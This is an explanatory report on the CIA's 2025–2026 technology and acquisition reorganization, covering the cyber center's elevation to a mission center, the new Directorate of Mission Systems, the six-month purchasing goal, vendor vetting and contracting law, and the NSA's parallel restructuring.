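# The CIA's 2026 technology reorganization and its plan to buy new technology within six months

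## What the CIA announced and what came before it

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is the United States' foreign intelligence service. It collects information about other countries, much of it from human sources, analyzes it for the president and other senior officials, and carries out covert action. During 2025 and the first half of 2026, the agency reorganized its digital division, raised the standing of its cyber operations unit, issued new rules for buying technology and opened an office for dealing with companies. In a speech in Washington on 30 June 2026, Director John Ratcliffe described these changes and a goal of completing most purchases within six months. The changes were separate, and at least one dates from October 2025, though much of the July press coverage treated them as one new reorganization.

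### Directorates, mission centers and offices

The CIA organizes its staff by both directorate and mission center. The five directorates are permanent divisions, each built around a kind of work, and they cover analysis, operations, science and technology, support, and digital systems. A mission center brings people from all the directorates together around one region or problem. The CIA's *Ask Molly* (2024), a question-and-answer column on the agency's website, compares directorates to the branches of the armed forces and mission centers to the combatant commands. The army recruits, trains and promotes a soldier, while a regional command decides what that soldier does in the field. Similarly, a data scientist might belong to the digital directorate for a whole career but work in the China Mission Center for some of those years.

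The CIA's *Organization* page lists eleven mission centers. Seven each cover a region, and four each cover an issue: counterterrorism, counterintelligence, weapons proliferation and, the newest, cyber operations. Mission centers don't belong to directorates, so a unit that becomes one leaves its directorate.

The CIA has offices around the director that are neither directorates nor mission centers, including those for legal affairs, relations with Congress, and procurement. A CIA chart from October 2015 already placed the Procurement Executive outside the five directorates, and the CIA's page for business partners calls the body the Office of the Procurement Executive. Much of the press coverage got this terminology wrong.

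### From a stated need to a working tool

A commercial product reaches a CIA officer in three steps. First, someone in the agency states a need, which the CIA calls a mission requirement. Second, the agency signs a contract with a company that can meet it. Third, the agency approves the product to run on its networks, known as security authorization or authority to operate. Officers cannot use the product until the agency approves it, even if the CIA bought it quickly.

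*Purchase time* runs from the stated need to the signed contract, while *time to use* runs from the stated need to permission to operate the product. If the CIA signs a contract five months after stating a need and authorizes the software nine months later, purchase time is five months and time to use is fourteen.

In the prepared text of his June speech, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) said that before he took office the CIA needed as long as 24 months to acquire a technology for agency-wide use, and then at least nine more for the security assessment. If the agency cut the acquisition time to six months but not the assessment time, an officer would still wait at least 15 months. The CIA's public statements differ on which period it plans to shorten. In a press release of 9 February 2026, the agency committed to shortening the whole process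 from defining a requirement to receiving operating authority. In his speech, Ratcliffe set a goal of completing "most acquisitions within six months", but he did not say at what point an acquisition counts as complete.

### The changes in order

The directorate that Ratcliffe recast, the Directorate of Digital Innovation (DDI), began work on 1 October 2015 under Director John Brennan, alongside ten new mission centers. It was the agency's first new directorate since 1963, according to the CIA's announcement that day. The CIA's *Directorate of Digital Innovation* page describes it as a merger of information technology, data, artificial intelligence, cyber collection, cyber defense and open-source intelligence, which is drawn from publicly available material. The Center for Cyber Intelligence (CCI), which runs the agency's cyber operations, was part of the directorate.

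Brennan's plan, which followed an internal 90-day review, called on the CIA to embrace the digital revolution and let people at lower levels make decisions. Ratcliffe also wants new technology in officers' hands and authority pushed down to "the lowest possible level". But he has moved some of the agency's digital work out of the single directorate where Brennan had gathered it.

Ratcliffe, who had served as Director of National Intelligence in 2020 and 2021, took office on 23 January 2025. At his confirmation hearing he had promised a CIA less averse to risk, including in cyberspace. The first of the changes he later described in Washington was the promotion of CCI to a mission center, which The Record's *CIA director quietly elevated agency's cyber espionage division* dates to October 2025. The CIA informed Congress but made no public announcement at the time, possibly because of the long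 government shutdown. A CIA spokeswoman, Liz Lyons, later explained the decision on the record. The agency also moved the work of the Transnational and Technology Mission Center into other offices.

The October date is reasonably well supported. CCI was not on the CIA's December 2024 list of mission centers but is on the current one, so the change happened between the two. The public source for the month itself is The Record.

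Efstathia Fragogiannis became the CIA's procurement chief in November 2025, according to Washington Technology's *CIA announces new acquisition framework to speed tech adoption* (2026), which cites a CIA official, and GovCIO Media's *IC Agencies 'Operate in the Gray' to Accelerate Acquisition*. Fragogiannis came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, and leads the work on the Acquisition Framework, the purchasing rules that the CIA announced on 9 February 2026. On 5 June President Trump issued NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in the national security agencies. The memorandum was separate from the CIA's reorganization, though Insurance Journal (2026) judged CIA Director Ratcliffe's remarks later that month to be broadly in line with it.

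Two of the changes have no public start date. One is the conversion of DDI into the Directorate of Mission Systems (DMS), a narrower division responsible for cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. Ratcliffe's prepared text says only that the CIA had "recently undertaken" it. The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency's tech approach*, which covers the speech as delivered, reports that "last year" he had elevated CCI and transformed DDI. That seems to put the conversion in 2025, but the sentence is a paraphrase, and "last year" may apply only to the elevation of CCI. The CIA's page on its director credits DMS to Ratcliffe's tenure without giving a date, and an undated CIA graphic of its offices still uses the old name. The conversion could have begun at any point in the roughly seventeen months from January 2025 to June 2026.

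The other is the Office of Corporate Partnerships, which the CIA intends as companies' single point of access. Ratcliffe said only that the agency had established it. In his prepared text, he mentions SpaceX, Amazon, Google and Dell because he had personally invited their leaders to the CIA early in his tenure, and Insurance Journal reported the remark in that sense too. FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* instead reports that the office had already opened its doors to the four companies, but the visits Ratcliffe described don't show when the office started.

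| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2015 | DDI and ten mission centers begin work |
| 23 January 2025 | Ratcliffe takes office as director |
| October 2025 | CCI becomes a mission center (The Record's date) |
| November 2025 | Fragogiannis joins as procurement chief |
| 9 February 2026 | The CIA announces the Acquisition Framework |
| 5 June 2026 | President Trump issues NSPM-11 |
| By 30 June 2026, exact dates not public | DMS replaces DDI; the Office of Corporate Partnerships opens |
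| 30 June 2026 | Ratcliffe describes the changes at the Amazon Web Services summit |
| 16 July 2026 | The CIA publishes the prepared text |

### The speech of 30 June

Ratcliffe spoke at a public-sector conference run by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business and a longtime supplier to the CIA. Many of his listeners sold technology to the government or hoped to. He conceded that the CIA "hasn't always been the easiest agency to work with", and blamed its security requirements and its poorly coordinated approaches to companies. The speech was partly a pitch to vendors, which is a reason to treat its claims about speed with some caution.

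He argued that emerging technology ranks with China as the agency's top priority, and cited recent operations as proof of its value, including the search for a crewman of an F-15E shot down over Iran. He then described the changes: the purchasing rules, the partnerships office, DMS, CCI, and a "data sprint" to standardize the agency's data and make it easier to search. He ended with the wider use of AI.

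He presented most of this as already done, so Insurance Journal's report that he "promised to make organizational changes" is misleading. The CIA still had to finish the data work, get new tools to officers, and meet the six-month goal.

His spoken words also differed in places from the prepared text that the CIA published sixteen days later. In the prepared text, the agency is "stripping away cumbersome red tape". MeriTalk, which covers government technology, quoted him as saying "We've stripped away all of the cumbersome red tape", which describes the work as finished. Accounts of the six-month goal differ in the same way. The prepared text has the CIA "moving towards" the goal, and Bennet (2026) likewise wrote in *CIA Director John Ratcliffe Reports on Milestones in Tech Procurement Reform* that the agency was "working toward" it. In its account of the summit, Amazon reported that he described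 timelines already cut to under six months.

Amazon used the summit to announce up to $1 billion in credits for intelligence agencies that move their computing onto its cloud. Its account also says Ratcliffe confirmed that the CIA would take part. He may well have said so on stage, but Amazon has the most to gain from the remark, and the CIA left it out of the prepared text it published. Where the accounts conflict, the prepared text is the safer guide to what the agency was willing to state officially, while the reporters' quotations are better evidence of what the audience heard.

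### Where "AI and quantum computing" came from

The usual summary is that the CIA reorganized its acquisition and technology directorates in July 2026 to prioritize AI and quantum computing. (Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to work on certain problems that ordinary computers can't practically solve.) This wording comes from the press. On the day of the speech, FedScoop wrote that the CIA had reorganized "several of its key acquisition and tech directorates to better embrace" such technologies. A day later, SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing*, a short brief based on FedScoop's story, kept "embrace" in the headline but used "prioritize" in the text. Bordoloi (2026), in *CIA Restructures Technology and Acquisition Offices to Accelerate AI Adoption*, repeated the AI and quantum framing on 10 July. By September, CyberScoop's *CIA's Michael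 Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates* attributed FedScoop's sentence, almost word for word, to Ratcliffe.

The word "quantum" appears once in the prepared text, in a list with AI and biotechnology of advances "rewriting the reality of conflict". Ratcliffe tied none of the organizational changes to it. The summary's claim about AI has much better support, since he gave AI its own passage and called it a field in which the CIA "must excel". But the reasons he gave for the changes were mostly older, more routine problems, such as slow purchasing, scattered contacts with companies, and data that officers cannot easily find or combine.

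The plural "directorates" is also a mistake. The CIA recast one directorate, DDI. Procurement got new rules and a new chief, but it was already an office and remains one. Most of the coverage appeared in July, when the CIA released the text of the speech, but every change Ratcliffe described in it as complete was in place by 30 June.

### What the public can check

In 2015 the CIA announced its new directorate on the day it opened. Within about a week it issued a chart naming the units inside each directorate, with CCI and the open-source group both under DDI. The agency has not published an order, a budget or a comparable chart for the changes of 2025 and 2026. The evidence consists of the prepared text, reporters' accounts of the speech, the February press release, a few unevenly updated CIA web pages, and what officials have said since.

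Two officials have added to what the CIA announced. AFCEA's *The U.S. Military's Achilles' Heel* reports that Fragogiannis spoke about acquisition times on a conference panel on 27 August. Deputy Director Michael Ellis discussed CCI, DMS and purchasing at a cybersecurity conference on 8 September. Both gave figures for the six-month effort, and both figures come from the agency itself. Ellis also cited an operation as proof of CCI's worth but gave no details of the methods or systems behind it.

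The Record's reporting on CCI comes closest to an outside check, because it draws on former officials who spoke anonymously as well as on the CIA's spokeswoman. One former Trump administration official called the promotion "a big deal" because it brings the center more money and a stronger voice. The reporting covers only the cyber center, and almost all public information about the purchasing reforms and the partnerships office comes from the CIA itself.

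## How the CIA divided its technology and cyber work

For about a decade, DDI handled nearly all of the CIA's digital work, from running the agency's own networks to hacking foreign ones. Ratcliffe has split up that work. Cyber operations left the directorate when CCI became a mission center, and DMS kept most of the rest. The open-source officers no longer belong to the directorate either, and the CIA has not said publicly where they went.

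### What DDI combined, and why

In *Unclassified Version of March 6, 2015 Message to the Workforce*, Brennan (2015) argued that digital technology could improve every kind of CIA mission but also endangered the agency's operations and secrets. He made the new directorate responsible for speeding up the use of digital and cyber tools across the agency and for overseeing the careers and professional standards of the CIA's digital specialists.

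The CIA built most of the Directorate of Digital Innovation (DDI) from existing groups. Its open-source group descends from a service that began monitoring foreign broadcasts, including Nazi Germany's, in 1941. Its cyber operators came from units that the science and operations directorates each set up in the 1980s and 1990s, according to the CIA's *Intelligence in a Digital World* (2024). By 2015 much of the expertise was in the Information Operations Center, which analyzed foreign threats to American computer systems. Michael Hayden, CIA director from 2006 to 2009, said in FCW's *Inside the CIA's new Digital Directorate* (2015) that the agency had waited for that center's skills to mature before spreading them more widely. DDI soon began sending officers to work inside mission centers overseas.

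The CIA later said it had put offensive and defensive cyber work together for "better integration, coordination, and transparency". DDI was also meant to improve the technology officers used day to day. Stephen Slick, a former CIA official, told FCW that the agency's technical skill had rarely reached individual officers' workstations. Sean Roche, DDI's deputy director, planned to track whether the directorate deployed new applications faster.

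Ratcliffe complained that buying and approving an agency-wide technology could still take years when he arrived, after nine years of a unified directorate. DDI may have shortened the wait, but there are no public figures for 2015 to compare against.

### Where each function went

Ratcliffe named functions in his speech rather than going through DDI's offices one by one, so the table matches his description to the offices the CIA listed in 2024.

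| Function | Office within DDI | Present home |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | CCI | CCI, as a mission center |
| Cybersecurity | Office of Cyber Security | DMS |
| Computers and networks | Chief information officer's staff | DMS |
| Data management | Agency Data Office | DMS |
| Open-source intelligence | Open Source Enterprise | Outside DMS; exact place not public |
| Work with private-sector innovators | Digital Futures | Not public |

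The Center for Cyber Intelligence (CCI) was already doing offensive cyber work inside the Directorate of Digital Innovation (DDI), so the main change was who it reports to, although FedScoop described CCI as taking on offensive duties that DDI had shed. Ratcliffe did not assign AI, another of DDI's fields, to any one unit.

The largest gap in the public account is where the Open Source Enterprise now sits. Besides collecting foreign media and online material for the CIA, it sets professional standards for open-source work across all the US intelligence agencies. The CIA still lists open-source collection among the services it manages for the other agencies, so the function has probably stayed at the CIA. The Directorate of Analysis would be a logical place for it, but that is a guess. *The IC’s New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies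 (CSIS), describes the group's repeated moves within the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies.

A breach in November 2026 showed why it matters who is responsible for these systems. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, confirmed a New York Times report that intruders had broken into an open-source analysis system. A person familiar with the breach told him that it had exposed only limited, unclassified information. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress said that analysts' searches can still reveal what the United States is watching and what it is missing, and that such networks are hard to secure because they must stay connected to the public internet.

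Under the new division, DMS handles cybersecurity and another unit does the open-source work. It is not publicly known which of them was responsible for protecting this system. The CIA declined to comment, and no evidence so far links the breach to the reorganization.

### What mission-center status changes

CCI's leaders, whose names the CIA does not usually disclose, now report directly to Ratcliffe, according to The Record, and the cyber mission gets priority access to money and staff. Previously, they would have had to request both through the head of DDI, who also had to pay for computers, data and open-source work.

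CCI was already large before this. A former CIA official described it to The Record as a "huge outfit with a huge budget". According to FCW, the CIA's budget request for fiscal 2013 set aside $685.4 million for operations on computer networks, while the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, asked for $1 billion. The figures come from a classified budget leaked by Edward Snowden.

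Ellis made the official case in his September remarks, saying that the new status let the agency "focus priority on the cyber mission" and match resources to it. He also argued for organizing around missions more generally. According to CyberScoop, the change could bring cyber specialists closer to the officers who plan and run operations. Cyber teams collect material from foreign systems, analysts compare it with reports from human sources and satellite images, and planners turn the result into something people in the field can use. Under Brennan's 2015 rules, the head of a mission center is accountable for that whole effort in one area, while the heads of directorates are accountable for the skills of their professions.

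Those rules don't establish which directorate, if any, CCI's hackers belong to, and the CIA has not said. CIA officers assigned to mission centers normally still belong to a directorate. DDI trained the agency's cyber officers and set the standards for their work, and Ratcliffe says that DMS has no offensive duties. The hackers' directorate would affect who hires and promotes them and where they go after a tour in CCI.

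Mission-center status also depends on who is director. A former intelligence official told The Record that directors grant it to things that are obviously important or that they have made a strategic priority. Ratcliffe dissolved the Transnational and Technology Mission Center, a Biden-era unit that looked for new technologies useful in gathering intelligence. He still treats emerging technology as a top priority, so a director can close a center without losing interest in its subject. The Global Issues center, one of the ten that the CIA opened in 2015, is also missing from the current list.

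CCI's higher rank does not let it launch cyberattacks at its own discretion. At his confirmation hearing, Ratcliffe said that he wanted to build offensive tools, but that using them would be a policy decision for others. A former CIA official told The Record that if the government wants to deter foreign hackers, the job will fall to the Pentagon, whose Cyber Command may also want to be more aggressive. There has also been friction between the CIA and the NSA. Hayden told FCW that the CIA tended to use its access to foreign networks to act, while the NSA preferred to watch, and that the agencies needed a formal process to avoid interfering with each other.

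In his speech, Ratcliffe called CCI a sword and DMS a shield against attacks on "our critical infrastructure". His claim about DMS is hard to reconcile with its described duties. The security office that DMS appears to have inherited defends the CIA's own systems, and no public information suggests that it has begun to guard power grids or pipelines.

### The data sprint

For the data sprint, Ratcliffe has promised common standards across the CIA, better ways to combine separate data collections, and training for officers in the new tools. He said on 30 June that the work was already under way, according to The Record.

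This work has to be done before AI can help analysts much. Suppose three CIA offices hold records on the same arms dealer. One office spells his name from the Arabic, another from a Russian document, and the third has only his phone number. An experienced analyst might know to search three times. A program that searches for one spelling will find one record, and an AI tool summarizing the results will leave out the other two. The summary may still read well, so the analyst has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

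Standardizing the data means agreeing on how to write names, dates and places, and linking records that refer to the same person. Each record also needs a label showing its source and who may read it. Without reliable labels, a search tool's builders must either risk showing officers secrets they aren't allowed to see or keep most of the data out of the tool.

In 2019 the CIA began re-engineering how it manages intelligence data so that any officer with a valid need could find it, according to the CIA's 2024 account of DDI. The new sprint has much the same aim. The earlier project may have fallen short, or the agency's data may have outgrown it. Ratcliffe gave no deadline, budget or measure of completion for the new sprint.

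One obstacle is that the central IT staff has not always controlled the systems that hold the data. For years, CIA units built and ran their own systems outside the central network, citing speed and mission needs. The CIA's internal *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), which Senator Ron Wyden later published in redacted form, called this "shadow IT". Security is another obstacle, because data that officers can easily find is also easier for a disloyal officer to steal. The task force was investigating a theft of that kind.

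### Attack and defense under one head

People who break into foreign networks learn how intruders think, and their colleagues in defense can use that knowledge. If CCI finds a flaw in a commercial product that the CIA also runs, the defenders can protect the agency's copies. Fortune (2016) reported that politicians made this argument in 2016, when the NSA was planning to merge its attackers and defenders. A joint unit also saves on staff, because both sides need people who understand malware and can take software apart, and such people are scarce. Before 2015 the CIA had scattered its computer specialists among several directorates, and part of DDI's purpose was to end that.

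The same flaw can also put the two sides' interests in conflict. If the agency tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer can fix the product for everyone, including the CIA's targets, and CCI loses a way into those targets' systems. Civil liberties groups and a presidential review board warned of such conflicts of interest at the NSA, as MeriTalk reported at the time of the merger. Someone in charge of both sides may also come to favor attack, because a successful operation can win praise from the president, while a year without a breach earns little.

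The best evidence from the CIA itself comes from its task force's investigation of a theft. In spring 2016, about six months after DDI opened, an employee stole between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data, including hacking tools from the network where CCI developed its software. The agency did not notice until WikiLeaks announced in March 2017 that it had the tools. A court later sentenced Joshua Schulte, a software engineer who prosecutors said had worked in CCI.

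The task force found that CCI had put building cyber weapons ahead of securing its own systems. Users shared administrators' passwords, there were no effective controls on removable drives, and nobody monitored what people did on the network. CCI also had not prepared for a leak of its tools. Yet the network had passed its certification and met every agency requirement of the time. The task force also blamed the CIA for never giving any one officer the power to make sure all its systems were secure and stayed secure.

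Putting attackers and defenders under one leader did not by itself make the attackers careful. The case is weaker evidence on whether joining them was a mistake, because DDI was only months old and the task force traced the lapses to a culture that had developed over years.

CCI now has more money and a direct line to the director, which could make it easier for CCI to refuse when DMS asks it to slow down for the sake of security. But DMS has no hacking operations of its own to protect and may be stricter than DDI was. Much depends on whether DMS can impose rules on CCI's networks, and the CIA has not said. The directorate's full name, the Directorate of Mission Systems, might indicate that it can. The task force used "mission system" for any system that a mission unit manages itself, and it found the worst weaknesses in those systems. If DMS has taken charge of them, it could close the gap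 that the task force described, but the name may not mean that.

The NSA offers a longer test. In 2016 its director, Michael Rogers, began a reorganization called NSA21, which merged the signals intelligence directorate, responsible for eavesdropping and hacking, with the directorate that protected government networks. CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense* reported that Curtis Dukes, the head of the defensive side, promised at a briefing that his staff would keep protecting military and intelligence networks. In October 2019, less than two years after completing the merger, the NSA set up a new Cybersecurity Directorate with some staff from the merged directorate.

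Matishak (2026) reports in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that current and former officials now regard NSA21 as a failure that added bureaucratic confusion. This is only modest evidence against joining attack and defense, because the officials spoke anonymously and complained about confusion in general, which any large reorganization can cause.

### The NSA's plan for five mission centers

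The NSA is reorganizing again, and more drastically than the CIA. In early September 2026 its director, General Joshua Rudd, told the workforce that the agency would form five mission centers, for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. Sources told Matishak that the centers would replace the existing directorates and that the main aim was to get intelligence to the battlefield faster. The CIA has kept its directorates alongside its mission centers.

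Like the CIA, the NSA is separating cyber attack from defense. It expects to put Tailored Access Operations, its elite hacking group, under global intelligence, apart from the cybersecurity center. AI gets its own center at the NSA but not at the CIA, and Ratcliffe spoke of AI as something for the whole CIA to adopt.

Rudd gave the NSA 30 days to make the changes, and officials said that he and his deputy knew the pace would "break things". DiMolfetta reported in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (2026) that work was expected to start in October, and a former official told Matishak that the centers should be fully operational by January 2027. When the plan became public, the NSA had not decided what would happen to some newer units, such as its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, or how its relationship with Cyber Command would change.

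Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA from 2018 to 2024, called the overhaul "probably necessary" but said its success would depend on how the agency carried it out (Otto, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'*, 6 October 2026). He also worried about staffing, saying that 13.5 percent of the government's national security workforce could retire immediately. The NSA was hiring again alongside the reorganization, after an unsettled start to the Trump presidency (Intelligence Online, *En parallèle de sa réorganisation, la NSA relance ses embauches*, 2 November 2026). Public reporting does not make clear whether any of the five centers is working yet. The NSA abandoned its previous attempt, a plan called EVO25 to consolidate its offices, which began around the start of 2025.

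### Venezuela and Iran as proof

CIA leaders point to recent operations as evidence that their approach works. Their most specific claim is about Operation Absolute Resolve, in which US special forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in early January 2026. Ellis said in September that CCI's cyber operations had produced the intelligence that allowed the forces to find and seize Maduro within four minutes of landing. He cited the raid in support of the decision to make CCI a mission center. CyberScoop noted that he did not explain how cyber intelligence had established where Maduro was, or how the agency had checked the information.

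Even if Ellis is right about what CCI did, the raid doesn't prove that the new structure made it possible. CCI had existed for a decade but had been a mission center for only about three months. Getting into a well-defended foreign network and learning its owner's habits can take longer than that, so some of the work may have begun while CCI was still part of DDI. Crediting the new structure would require knowing what CCI could do in January that it could not have done the previous summer.

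Ellis's claim was about finding Maduro, not about the blackout in Venezuela during the raid. President Trump attributed the blackout to a cyberattack, but experts told CyberScoop that the visible physical strikes alone could explain it.

The Iranian examples are even weaker. In his June speech, Ratcliffe praised the CIA's intelligence for Operation Midnight Hammer, in which more than 120 US aircraft took part in strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. CCI did not become a mission center until that October, so any evidence the operation offers about structure favors the old one. The search for the F-15E crewman shot down on Good Friday 2026 came after the change. Ratcliffe called it "technology-enabled" but did not say which technology the agency used or which part of the CIA supplied it.

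### How an insider could tell a working split from a relabeling

An officer inside the CIA could check for the signs below, though outsiders cannot. These signs are based on the faults that the task force found in 2017 and the questions that the CIA has left open.

| What to look at | A working split | A relabeling |
|---|---|---|
| Money | CCI defends its own budget before the director | CCI's money still comes through the old DDI channels |
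| Careers | Cyber officers know which directorate trains and promotes them | Nobody is sure, or two offices each claim the job |
| Security of CCI's networks | DMS monitors them and can shut one down | CCI polices itself or gets waivers |
| Software flaws | CCI has a set time in which to warn DMS about flaws in products the CIA uses | Warnings depend on who knows whom |
| Leaked tools | CCI has a plan ready for each tool that might leak | Planning starts after the leak |
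| Data | An analyst can find CCI's reporting in the same search as other sources | The analyst still has to ask CCI for it |
| Open-source work | It has a named head, a budget and someone responsible for its security | Its staff have a new address and the same unanswered questions |
| Field operations | Cyber officers join the planning at the start | Planners call them in once the plan is set |

The security of CCI's networks is probably the best place to start. An insider could find out who is responsible for it by asking who received the last alert from CCI's development network and what that person had the power to do about it.

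## How a company reaches the CIA, is vetted and gets a contract

Before the CIA can buy a new commercial product, the company selling it has to find someone at the agency who wants it, pass a security check and agree on terms with a contracting officer. Ratcliffe set up the Office of Corporate Partnerships to help companies find that person. The Acquisition Framework is supposed to speed up vetting and contracting. The CIA has not published the framework's rules, so the public knows about it mainly from a press release a few paragraphs long.

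### Finding someone to talk to

The Office of Corporate Partnerships is meant to be the single point of contact for companies, but the CIA has not said who runs it, how companies can contact it or what it can decide. The CIA's *Technology Collaboration* page, the agency's guide for companies, does not mention the office. It lists three groups inside the agency and three organizations outside it, and advises companies to choose among them based on their size and how mature their technology is.

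| Route | Whom it suits | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| CIA Labs | Universities, laboratories and companies still doing research in fields such as AI, biotechnology and quantum computing | Joint research projects |
| Digital Gateway | Companies with a new technology that officers could soon use | Talks about what the CIA needs and what might meet the need |
| Office of the Procurement Executive | Companies ready to bid for a contract | Notices of opportunities and industry events |
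| In-Q-Tel | Startups whose products might suit intelligence agencies | Investment and a link to the agencies |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | Researchers attempting a breakthrough rather than an improvement | Research funding from the Pentagon |
| Defense Innovation Unit | Companies with a commercial product that the military could use | Prototype work for the Pentagon, delivered in 12 to 24 months |

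Digital Gateway seems to do much the same job as the new Office of Corporate Partnerships, since the CIA has also put it in charge of "vendor engagement". The new office may have absorbed Digital Gateway, may supervise it or may work beside it. According to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for all the intelligence agencies, its director has said that IARPA should be "the front door" for their emerging technology needs. A company selling to several agencies therefore still has several places to start.

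The largest technology companies have little need for an office to put them in touch with the CIA, since Director Ratcliffe himself invited several of their leaders to the agency. The office would make more difference to a company whose founder he has never met.

A company can register on the CIA's unclassified vendor portal, which carries purchasing information and announces events. But registration may not be enough to attend the industry days and exchanges where CIA officers explain what they expect to buy. The CIA describes the audience for these events as current and prospective vendors "already cleared to conduct business with the Agency". In The Federal Drive's *CIA emphasizes speed under new acquisition framework* (2026), Justin Doubleday of Federal News Network said the agency wanted to go beyond its usual classified contractors, so he would watch for open industry days and public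 requests for information.

The simplest way for a company to reach the CIA is through the contact form on the agency's website. The company describes its technology and expertise, and adds the keyword "private-sector" to speed up the response. It then receives a reference number. The CIA replies within 45 days if it is interested but does not promise to send refusals, so a company that has heard nothing by then has probably been turned down. This wait may not count toward the six-month goal, because purchase time starts when someone in the CIA states a need, and an unsolicited offer can arrive before that happens.

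### Vetting the company

The CIA has not published its vetting criteria. Agencies that buy for classified work generally look at who owns a company, where its money comes from, who supplies its parts and whether it has the staff and facilities to protect secrets.

Investigators examine a company's ownership and investment because a foreign fund with a board seat, for example, might learn that the CIA is a customer or press the company to alter the product. They also have to identify the fund's own investors. In a supply chain check, they ask similar questions about the product, such as who wrote its software libraries, who made its chips and who can send it updates after the sale.

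Clearances are the hardest part for a small company. Staff who will see classified information need background investigations and an approved place to work with it. A company generally cannot apply for its own clearance, because an agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. A startup without a clearance may therefore be unable to read the description of a need that its product would meet. If the CIA buys a finished product and runs it on the agency's own machines, however, the maker may not have to learn anything secret.

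Before the reform, a company that had satisfied one CIA office could face the same questions from another. The agency has not explained why, but the responsibility placed on its contracting officers is a likely reason. *Innovative Changes Enhancing CIA Acquisition* (INSA, 2021), an account of a talk hosted by an intelligence industry association, reports that Margaret Augustine, then the CIA's procurement executive, said these officers were responsible for a purchase "from cradle to grave". An officer who is accountable for the whole purchase has good reason to repeat a check that someone else made. The officer may also have lacked permission to see the records of the earlier check.

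Under the framework, the CIA vets vendors centrally. Doubleday said the vetting covers both security and performance, and that offices across the agency can share the results. If three offices would each take two months to vet a company, one after the other, sharing the results would cut the company's wait from six months to two. For individuals, the text of the National Security Act published by GovInfo already requires the Director of National Intelligence to ensure that every intelligence agency recognizes a clearance granted by any other, including in its contracts. That helps a cleared engineer who changes projects, but it does not settle whether the engineer's employer is safe to buy from.

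A shared file also spreads mistakes, because all the offices rely on one judgment instead of making separate checks that may catch each other's errors. The file can go out of date too, for example if a company passes in March and accepts a foreign investor in June. The National Security Act requires continual monitoring of contractors' employees who are eligible for classified information, but the CIA has not said whether it monitors companies' ownership in the same way. Nor has it said whether a rejected company can find out why or appeal. In the past such a company could try another office, but now one refusal might shut it out of the whole agency.

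### The CIA's own purchasing law

In its February announcement, the CIA said that the framework gives it "clear pathways" to use its "unique authorities" to acquire essential capabilities, bring in prototypes of breakthrough technology, and modernize core systems. It did not name the authorities. Dille, covering the announcement for MeriTalk, also noted the lack of detail. The agency most likely meant its powers under the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949, which gives it more freedom to buy and spend than most government agencies have.

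Section 3 of the act lets the CIA use certain purchasing powers from title 10, the part of US law that governs the armed forces. Counsel Stack's *Procurement authorities* gives the current list, which includes rules on competition, kinds of contract and payment in advance. Title 10 normally requires open competition but makes exceptions, such as when only one company can do the work, the need is urgent, or revealing the need would compromise national security.

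The secrecy exception is the natural one for an intelligence agency. If the CIA advertised for software that could transcribe a dialect spoken in one province of one country, that country's government would learn from the notice where to look. Under the exception, the agency can quietly approach a few companies instead. This keeps the purchase secret and probably saves time, but the CIA may pay more or miss a better product, because companies that never hear of a purchase can't offer a lower price or complain about the choice.

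Section 8, which covers spending, is broader. It lets the CIA spend money on purposes necessary to its functions "notwithstanding any other provisions of law", as reproduced in OpenJurist's *50 USC 403j*. A further clause lets the director account for confidential spending simply by certifying the amount. Congress allows the Director of National Intelligence to authorize another intelligence agency to use the CIA's purchasing powers if the national intelligence budget pays for more than half of the purchase. The agency's head must first explain in writing why its existing powers are not enough. Congress did not extend the clause on confidential spending to the Director of National Intelligence.

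Zachioti (2026), in *Πρώην πράκτορας της CIA έκλεψε 194 εκατ. δολάρια*, reported for HuffPost's Greek edition that a former CIA officer had stolen $194 million intended for covert missions, and that the FBI had found gold bars, cash and watches. He had got his job partly by lying about his degrees and his career in the US Navy. The man was an employee, not a vendor, and nothing connects the case to the Acquisition Framework. But it involved failures to check claims about someone's past and to track money, and both controls also matter in buying technology.

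### Ordinary contracts and the faster alternatives

Most federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a government-wide rulebook. An agency describes what it wants, companies compete, and officials judge the bids by criteria announced in advance. A losing bidder can protest, usually to the Government Accountability Office, which has 100 days to decide. This process suits a large purchase of something the buyer can specify precisely, such as 5,000 laptops. It works less well for a product the buyer has never seen. The rules also require record-keeping and accounting, which established contractors have departments to handle but a startup of twenty people does not. The rulebook has lighter procedures for commercial products, and the Trump administration has been rewriting it to make it shorter.

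An *other transaction* is an agreement outside those rules. The law defines it as something other than a standard contract, grant or cooperative agreement. It suits a prototype, when neither side knows yet whether the product will work for the agency. The two sides can negotiate terms that the rules would otherwise fix, such as who owns the code the company writes during the trial. After a successful prototype, the Pentagon can often sign a production agreement without another competition, provided it chose the prototype competitively. This saves time but makes the first choice especially important.

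With other transactions, the government loses some of its usual tools for checking a company's costs, and rival companies are less sure of their rights. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes* says it is still unclear whether a losing company can protest one of these agreements. In a case brought by Raytheon, a judge of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that they fell under his jurisdiction. If more judges agree, agencies will face more of the legal delay they use other transactions to avoid.

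Looser rules don't always bring in newcomers, either. The association cites prototype work on a sea-launched cruise missile, for which a Navy center made awards to four traditional defense contractors and one nontraditional company. This is an extreme case, since few startups can build a missile, but it shows that the rules alone don't decide who gets the work.

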